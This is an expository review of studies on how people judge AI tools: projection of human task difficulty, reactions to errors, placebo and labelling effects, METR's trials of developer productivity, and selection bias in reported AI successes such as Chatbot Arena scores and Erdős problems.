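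In the belief experiment, 911 people tried ten of these problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants in both groups earned money for accurate estimates. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly its true success rate. But participants estimated about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, when ChatGPT's success rate was about the same at every level of difficulty. A survey about only ChatGPT's overall ability at school mathematics would not have revealed this error.

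Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem, and revised their estimate for a hard one. As the theory predicts, a success raised their estimates more if the problem they saw was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The published regression implies that, between the easiest and hardest problems shown, the revision differed by about 13 percentage points after a success but only about five after a failure.

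### What projection costs

A false belief matters little if people still choose the right tool. In their delegation experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux therefore had participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, either to a person or to an AI, and see whether their pick succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people and half were hard. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. The success rates give the expected result of each policy:

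| Policy | Easy problems solved (of 10) | Hard problems solved (of 10) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for the hard problems only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy problems only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI can never settle on the best policy. Once she sees the AI beat people on hard problems, she concludes that it is more able and must beat them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing. If she uses it for nothing, she can continue that way indefinitely, because she never sees a result that might change her mind.

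The researchers expected less projection if the AI seemed less human. They randomly assigned 59 participants to see an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The other 58 saw a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer participants chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

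These results support the theory but don't rule out other explanations. More than half of the Morgan group chose the mixed policy that full projection rules out, so most of them were projecting partly or not at all. Luck also affects the results. A participant who gives 15 easy problems to each side would, on average, see people solve about 1.8 more than the AI, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The AI would therefore look better on easy problems about 17% of the time by chance, and an open-minded participant who saw this would sensibly use it for everything. Luck can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, but it may account for much of the 15%.

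In an earlier, larger sample of 309 participants, the black box again reduced the share who used AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that these participants had misjudged which problems people found hard. For the second sample, they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school", and the black box did increase the share who chose the best policy.

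The mistake also cost participants little money. Using the AI for everything loses 1.2 right answers out of 20, or about 12 cents of a possible $2 bonus, while refusing to use it at all loses 4.3. An experiment in which both errors reduced the bonus equally would be a better test of which one people are prone to.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside mathematics, with a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject. If asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could misunderstand the question and give the first one.

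The researchers found five pairs of real failures in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one as more reasonable than the other. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two failures, either the more reasonable or the less reasonable ones from the pairs. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after unreasonable failures than after reasonable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, used it.

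The last two figures represent about six and 15 people, so the link choices are better evidence. Because Dewey was equally accurate for both groups, their different estimates can't both have been right. Parents usually find its answers useful, so those who saw the unreasonable failures were probably too pessimistic. But they knew nothing about how Dewey worked, and a bizarre answer is a fair reason to wonder whether a program understands questions at all.

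### An experiment in which easy errors hardly mattered

If people expect an AI tool to find the same tasks hard that humans do, a tool that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

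Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least as high paid that price and wrote instructions for the tool. Because a person's bid doesn't affect the price she pays, her best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth to her. A bid of 25 cents suggests that she thinks success is about as likely as failure.

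More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. But it made little difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones. Before rounding, the estimated difference was about one cent, which could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anywhere from about one cent in the opposite direction to three or four cents in the predicted one, compared with the six-cent drop from one error to five. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

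The result also doesn't contradict Dreyfuss and Raux as directly as it may seem to, because the experiments differed in several ways:

| Experiment | What people saw | What they did next | Did failures that look worse in a human do more damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (Dreyfuss and Raux) | One result | Estimated the chance of success on one hard problem | Yes, by about five percentage points |
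| Parenting chatbot (Dreyfuss and Raux) | Three useful answers and two useless ones | Chose between the chatbot and articles | Yes, 39% chose the chatbot instead of 49% |
| Diagrams (Anthis and colleagues) | Ten results, with all errors at one end of the difficulty range | Bid money on eight new diagrams | Not significantly |

Participants in the diagram experiment could learn the tool's pattern of errors, unlike someone who sees one answer to one mathematics problem. The errors fell either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex, and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on complex ones. Their average bid might then stay the same, even though they had learned where the tool was weak.

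Anthis and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that people may not mind an AI with abilities unlike a human's as long as they can predict it. For example, people don't distrust a calculator for being unable to hold a conversation. The researchers propose a further experiment in which the errors follow a pattern that is hard to see.

The measured effect of errors also depends on the kind of response. Before and after the task, participants answered questions about how useful they expected AI to be for them. Easy errors lowered these expectations significantly more than hard ones did. People may therefore revise their opinion of a tool without changing what they will pay to use it. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors also bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the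 result needs a new test.

The bids were also cautious in a way unrelated to difficulty. After watching the tool succeed nine times out of ten, someone who expected the same success should have been willing to pay up to about 45 cents, but the average bid was 27. After five successes out of ten, the maximum should have been about 25 cents, and the average bid was 21. Some of the caution makes sense, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and might have doubted their own skill, but bids still fell much less than the tool's success rate did.

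### Carrying an impression from one task to the next

People use the same chatbot for many kinds of work, so they may carry an impression from one kind to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people three tasks with help from what appeared to be a single AI system. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

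Participants partly carried their estimates over from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher than another's began the next task about three to four points higher. A bad experience with grammar could therefore make people reluctant to ask the AI about pictures, where it was nearly always right.

Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over from one ability to another as irrational. A person who meets an unfamiliar AI can reasonably suppose that a system good at one thing was well made and is probably good at others. That assumption was false in this experiment because the researchers set each accuracy separately. Whether it misleads people about a real model depends on how strongly that model's abilities are correlated. Part of the link between people's estimates may also come from those who give high estimates for everything.

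Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction but too slowly. Before the first round, they had said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The researchers used these replies to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief. Suppose someone starts out believing that the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. After one wrong answer, her estimate should fall to 54% under Bayes' rule, because 60% of nine is 5.4, and 5.4 out of ten is 54%. Participants typically moved only about half as far, which would leave her at 57%.

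The participants were therefore slow to revise their beliefs, even by the standard of their own predictions. People in the older experiments with coloured chips also revised their beliefs too little. So being shown the right answer every time, as these participants were, does not quickly correct a bad first impression. Participants let the AI answer more often when they believed it was accurate, and less often when they felt confident in themselves.

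The slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found is compatible with the strong reaction to errors that Vafa and colleagues found, because a person can change her beliefs after every error she sees and still change them too little. Vafa and colleagues counted how often a single answer changed a belief, while Biswas and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved in total.

Researchers can also generalize too freely. Some social scientists now use language models in place of human participants, and test the method by checking whether a model's answers match people's in a known experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a match can lead researchers to expect the model to resemble people on related tasks. The model may have matched only because its training text described the experiment. The paper cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared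 models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

### How much can a few trials reveal about a current model?

Nobody appears to have directly repeated the experiments of Vafa and colleagues or of Dreyfuss and Raux with current models. Anthis and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues published in 2026, but they controlled the errors people saw, so their results concern how people react to errors rather than how current models fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as an open question whether users accurately judge how reliable AI agents are. It suggests that fluent writing may cause too much trust and widely reported failures too little trust, and it calls for studies that follow users over time.

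A repeat of the mathematics experiment with a newer model might well give different results. Projection did harm in the original experiment because ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to how hard people find the problems. If a newer model solved nearly all the problems, people who projected would mainly underrate it on the hard ones. But projection would be a useful guide if the model's remaining failures were mostly on problems that people also find hard.

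Small trials also reveal less about a model's failures as the model improves. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of answering ten questions in a row correctly, while a model that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance. Ten correct answers in a row are therefore decent evidence that a user has the better model, but the user learns almost nothing about where it fails, because none of the ten answers was wrong.

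In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) shows why those failures may turn up more often than a user expects. Gans pictures tasks as points along a line. The model knows some points well, and it becomes less reliable as a task gets further from them. Suppose there are two gaps between known points, one of width 1 and the other of width 9. The average gap is 5 wide, but a randomly chosen task has a 90% chance of landing in the wider one, so the gap around a random task is 8.2 wide on average (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9). If the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a random task is, on average, twice as wide as the average gap.

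In this model, more training adds known points and raises average reliability, but some wide gaps remain between them. A user who knows where those gaps are can do the tasks in them herself and safely delegate the rest, so knowing a model's weak spots can help her as much as having a better model. The theory assumes that tasks lie along a line and that users encounter them at random, but neither assumption fits real use very neatly. A programmer who asks for the same kind of code every day may stay within a single narrow gap, where the model is reliable, and could form an excellent opinion of a model that would regularly fail someone with different tasks.

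## How far do expectations shape what users report?

People often have an opinion of an AI system before they have seen it do anything. A programmer may have read that chatbots double everyone's speed, and a novelist may be sure that chatbots write lifeless prose. Researchers can measure how much such expectations matter by giving all participants the same system or text and varying only how it is described.

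### Help from an AI that did not exist

In medicine, a *placebo* is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill. Patients who take one often feel better because they expect to. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) looked for a similar effect in people who thought an AI was helping them.

In one experiment, 75 people unscrambled letters to form words. They did 40 puzzles without help and 40 with an AI that supposedly judged their stress through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty to suit them. There was no AI, and the puzzles came in random order both times.

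| Average out of 40 puzzles | With the supposed AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people expected to solve | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Puzzles they solved | 24.5 | 24.3 |

Participants did equally well with and without the AI, but afterwards they still thought they had done better with it. They had predicted their score on the AI puzzles almost exactly, but they solved three more of the other puzzles than they had expected. People can therefore overrate a tool because they underestimate how well they would do without it.

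Because everyone did both sets, some participants may have guessed that the researchers expected the AI to look useful. In another experiment, Kosch and colleagues assigned each of 255 people to only one condition. People told that an AI would respond to their mistakes expected to do better than people told they would get no help, and they also rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect, so the placebo effect depends on the story and on whether people can compare two conditions.

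In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a bad description would reverse the effect. They asked 64 people to identify letters that appeared for a twentieth of a second, and said that an AI would adjust the pace during half of the task. They told 31 people that the AI had previously improved performance and reduced stress, and the other 33 that it had done the opposite. Both groups expected to do better with the AI. On average, participants put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, but the true figures were about 180 and 179.

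Participants also responded seven milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was active. Kloft and colleagues take these gains as evidence that expecting help can slightly improve performance. But the gains were no larger among people who believed in the AI, and only 27 of the 64 fully believed in it, so belief may not have been the cause.

Another explanation for the optimism about an AI with a bad record is that some people hadn't taken in the warning. Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to another 90 people online, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This half still expected to be faster with the AI, but no longer expected to get more letters right.

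### How much does a description of a chatbot matter?

Descriptions can also affect how people judge a working chatbot. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people spend about 30 minutes with a chatbot that offered mental health support. They told one group that the chatbot cared about users, another that it would try to manipulate them, and a third that it had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot running GPT-3 and half to a version of the 1960s program ELIZA.

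Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that 88% of people who were told a chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it was neutral, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice as more effective. The descriptions affected people who talked to GPT-3 more than those who talked to ELIZA.

These higher ratings partly reflect real differences between the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly in return, so some of them may have had a better conversation. Expectations can't have this effect when people rate a finished text.

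Not every change of description has an effect. Critics of the AI industry often argue that human-sounding language, such as saying that a program "knows" or "decides", makes people trust it too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 people and eight pairs of imaginary products, including legal advisers, drones and language tutors. One product in each pair, chosen at random, was described in human terms and the other in mechanical terms. Participants chose which of the two they would trust more.

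When people thought of themselves as users, they chose the product with the human-sounding description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%. With that many choices, the true figure is unlikely to be more than a point or two away, so this kind of wording had at most a small effect overall. It may still matter for particular products. For example, it made people somewhat more likely to choose a recommender system or a personal assistant. Participants never used the products, so the experiment doesn't show whether such language changes trust once people have seen a system make mistakes.

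The descriptions in this experiment differed in wording but listed the same functions. By contrast, Kosch and colleagues told participants that an AI would help them, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues told theirs how a chatbot would treat them. People may respond mainly to what they are told a system will do.

Users' existing attitudes toward AI may also affect what they report. In Lee, Amores and colleagues' *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people played an investment game and received made-up predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. People who liked AI more rated its predictions as more valid, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale for every ten points on an attitude scale that ran from 4 to 40. Participants were randomly assigned flattering or unflattering predictions, and they rated the unflattering ones about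 1.2 points lower. A user's general view of AI may therefore matter less than whether she likes what it tells her, although only the effect of flattery was tested by random assignment.

### The same text with a different label

Mentioning AI raised people's hopes in the placebo experiments, but labelling a piece of writing as AI-generated usually lowers its rating. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked them to choose the more readable paragraph, the better news summary or the more persuasive argument. Some workers saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw labels that the researchers had secretly swapped. The researchers collected 16,200 judgements.

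Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used the same three conditions with literary writing. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 different styles. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in 30 of these styles, and asked 556 people which passage matched each style better. They also put the question to 13 language models. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's text:

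| Task and judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51% | 35% | 68% |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55% | 39% | 77% |
| Persuasive arguments (Zhu and colleagues) | 51% | 36% | 68% |
| Literary style, people (Haverals and Martin) | 55% | 48% | 62% |
| Literary style, language models (Haverals and Martin) | 49% | 30% | 64% |

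In every row, the AI's text did worst when it was labeled as AI-written and best when it was labeled as human-written. Zhu and colleagues report that true labels raised the preference for human text by "over 30%". This is a relative increase, equal to about 15 or 16 percentage points.

The effect on people was much smaller in the literary experiment, and even that may be an overestimate. The human label named Queneau, a celebrated author, so some participants may have deferred to his fame. Haverals and Martin tried plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and got similar results, but only from the language models. The models' strong reaction to labels also matters because developers increasingly use models to grade writing.

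Whether the label effect is a bias depends on what people are asked to judge. The author's identity has no bearing on which of two paragraphs is easier to read, so a judge who changes her answer because of it is making a mistake. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the label said AI had made them. The lower ratings for meaning are harder to call a mistake, because a viewer may care that a painting records somebody's experience. Similarly, someone who can't check the facts in a medical leaflet has good reason to ask who wrote it.

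A label can also raise the score of human work. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people rated ChatGPT's advertisements above those of human experts. The gap shrank when they learned who had written each one, because they rated the experts' work higher. This suggests that the penalty for AI work depends partly on whether readers can compare it with human work. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), readers who knew which plot summaries came from an AI found those less attractive. But when the researchers told readers that an AI had written all the summaries, including the human-written ones, they found both kinds more attractive than did readers who knew nothing about the authors, though they still rated both lower for readability.

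Readers still guess who wrote a text when the label is hidden. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge arguments, some participants suspected that comments labelled as human came from an AI because they seemed too polished. Others thought comments labelled as AI were written by humans because they contained typos. Zhu and colleagues found that people's guesses were little better than chance, so a reader may well rate a human author lower for writing too smoothly.

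Expectations about AI can therefore push judgements in either direction. Many people expect AI to make them faster at a task but to write worse than a person. The same user could overrate how much time a model saves her and underrate its writing.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Any benefit people report from an imaginary AI is an error, because the true benefit is zero. Nobody knows the true benefit of a real tool in advance, so researchers have to measure both the benefit and what users believe about it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, did this in a trial with 16 programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

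The developers were working on large, well-known software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for that task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

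The developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, recorded their screens and logged how long each task took. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks averaged two hours. At the end, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their speed. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
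|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The measured slowdown accounts for task difficulty, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Without this adjustment, the slowdown would be 34%.

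The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have hardly affected the developers' speed. It is much clearer that they misjudged the effect, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate of a 20% saving was wrong by 22 percentage points.

### Why did the developers not notice?

A developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. She could compare her average times with and without AI, but tasks vary so much that she would learn little. Suppose her tasks take two hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, and she does eight with AI and eight without. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard deviation of 30 minutes (60 × √(1/8 + 1/8)) due to chance. If AI slowed her down by 19%, it would add only 23 minutes to the average task. Even with perfect records, she would have about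 a 22% chance of finding that her AI tasks had been quicker.

Personal experience was therefore weak evidence, and it was not unreasonable for the developers to end up with estimates close to their forecasts. The forecasts misled them. The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI.

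AI may also have made the work feel quicker by making it easier. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort. A person who judges time by effort could then sincerely report saving time when they hadn't. Becker and colleagues also list the easier work as a possible reason for the slowdown, since some developers may have accepted working more slowly because it took less effort, but they found no clear evidence either way.

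### Why were they slower?

The developers were free to work without AI, so anyone who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues think excessive optimism was one cause of the slowdown, because it led developers to keep using AI where it didn't help.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: over-optimism, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the models, and the models' lack of access to knowledge the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result. AI seemed more useful for unfamiliar tasks. A developer who had never used Git hooks thought it had saved him three hours, although this is also an estimate,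 since he didn't observe how long the work would have taken without AI.

The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, suspected that the developers were still learning to use the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, and the only one with more than 50 hours of experience with it did work faster with AI, though a single developer could be faster for many reasons. Nate Rush, a co-author of the paper, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience than these developers. He added that long use of AI might also make people worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful in a trial simply by lowering the baseline.

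Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, and the trial can't rule that out. It also can't show how AI affected other programmers in early 2025, because the researchers looked for experts working on mature projects with strict standards and studied only 16. They warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

### What has changed since then

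METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole programming task on their own. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Period | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
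| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger and that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. The 2025 slowdown is a finding about older tools, so it would be a mistake to quote it as AI's effect on programmers today.

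The new figures are probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks, chosen by coin flip, without it. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

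Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same amount of time without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, so it would save 27% overall. If she keeps those four out of the experiment because she can't face doing them without AI, the researchers will find a saving of only 5%. The coin flip can't correct this error, because it only divides the tasks she submits.

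METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to do tedious work. Some were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they could not easily say how long either had taken.

Refusing to work without AI does not by itself prove a large benefit. The developers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time, and people may prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant. But if AI does save the most time for those who refuse to work without it, the experiment misses the largest savings. In this case, users' expectations affected the measured result as well as their reports.

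METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay so that more people accept the rules, or give everyone the same fixed tasks so that nobody can withhold any. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. Developers would then have no reason to choose tasks with the random assignment in mind, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise.

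### Can people report how much AI helps them?

Both the mistaken belief and the measured slowdown in the first trial came largely from the developers' own reports. The researchers calculated the slowdown from the times developers logged for each task, which could be compared with the screen recordings. People can report fairly well how long they spent on a task, but to say how much AI helps them, they must also estimate how long they would have needed without it.

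In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about the increase in value in several ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

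METR expects gains in speed to exceed gains in value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher used AI to build in one hour an interactive chart that would have taken her ten hours by hand. She did the job ten times as fast, but if the chart was worth only an hour of her ordinary work, she gained nothing from it. People who answer a question about value by thinking of their most impressive time savings will give too high a figure.

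METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that their answers were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial. But that knowledge could also have made them too pessimistic, so that their expectations biased their answers downwards. Or they may do work that AI helps with less. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't measure anyone's real output.

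METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two others because their descriptions did not match its impression of what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, although METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. Extreme claims are the most likely to be exaggerated, so these seven cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent.

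The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents were reasonably consistent across questions, but they could have been consistently mistaken.

No one can correct these figures by subtracting the error found in 2025, because the error could be larger or smaller now. Apart from its own trial, which had 16 developers using much older tools, METR knows of no study that has compared reported and measured gains in the same people on the same measure. If AI really does make some tasks several times faster, users will notice that much more easily than a 19% change in either direction.

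Surveys are still cheap, and they can cover kinds of work that would be very hard to test experimentally. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, not only the workers themselves. Respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but some gave figures above their whole estimated wage, and nobody had to pay. To give the answers consequences, METR suggests asking people how much money they would want in return for losing access, and then actually removing it for some of them for a month.

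## What can a collection of success cases show?

Most people learn what AI can do from success cases, such as a proof or a working program that somebody posted because it was impressive, rather than by running a trial. If the result is correct and the model really produced it, one such case proves that the model can do the task. It doesn't show that the model does the task reliably, which would also require counting the failures.

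### Existence and reliability

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, and 100 people each give it one independent try. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so there is about an 87% chance that at least one person gets a solution to post. The people who fail usually don't post about it.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
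|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost certain |

How much a reported success reveals about a model depends on the number of attempts. On a single attempt, a model that succeeds half the time is 25 times as likely to succeed as one that succeeds 2% of the time (0.5/0.02). Over 100 attempts, the better model is only about 1.15 times as likely to succeed at least once (1/0.87), so a report of a success barely helps to tell the two models apart.

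A 2% success rate can be useful. The model needs 50 attempts on average for each success, and if a computer can check the answers, the 49 failures waste only computing time. But a lawyer who had to read 50 draft contracts to find the good one would be better off writing the contract herself.

### Picking the best of several scores

Selection can also inflate a score when every version of a model does reasonably well. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score includes some random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. The excess grows with the number of versions:

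| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Using data collected between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google, and none to academic laboratories.

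To test how much luck alone could matter, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If these margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points above its true score.

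Choosing the highest-scoring version also brings some real improvement if the versions differ in quality. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds an error with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 points (√(10² + 10²)), and the highest of ten will be about 22 points above average. On average, half of this lead is real, so the company has picked a better model, but the published score is about 11 points too high. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove the excess.

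How much Meta gained is unknown, because the researchers couldn't see the scores of its private versions. Their simulations don't establish the size of the gain either, since one passage gives about 100 points from ten versions and another gives about 50 points from twenty. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the site.

### When an "open" problem was already solved

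The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website in 2023, marking which were solved. Hobbyists and AI companies later used the list as an informal test of AI. Mathematics suits this purpose because experts or a computer can check a proof whatever its origin. But "open" on the website could simply mean that Bloom hadn't come across a solution.

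GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that had been thought open, and in October 2025 claims spread that it had solved them itself. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the ten in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), along with ten more problems on which the model found partial progress. The searches were useful because people had been wasting effort on problems that were already solved, but they were evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, not that it could prove new theorems. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in the following months, mostly through literature searches.

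At Christmas, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price made the same mistake. They posted a proof of Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies Problem 397 as a question from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

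Real solutions followed within three months of the false claims of October, so anyone who had concluded from those claims that AI could not do original mathematics was wrong. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. The problem was minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about points in a plane that Erdős had made in 1946. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

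### The failures nobody reports

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has repeatedly warned that these successes are a skewed sample. He says that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to announce it, and that few others would share the news if they did. According to The Decoder, Tao also warns that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and that a problem that stayed open for 50 years may never have had a serious attempt.

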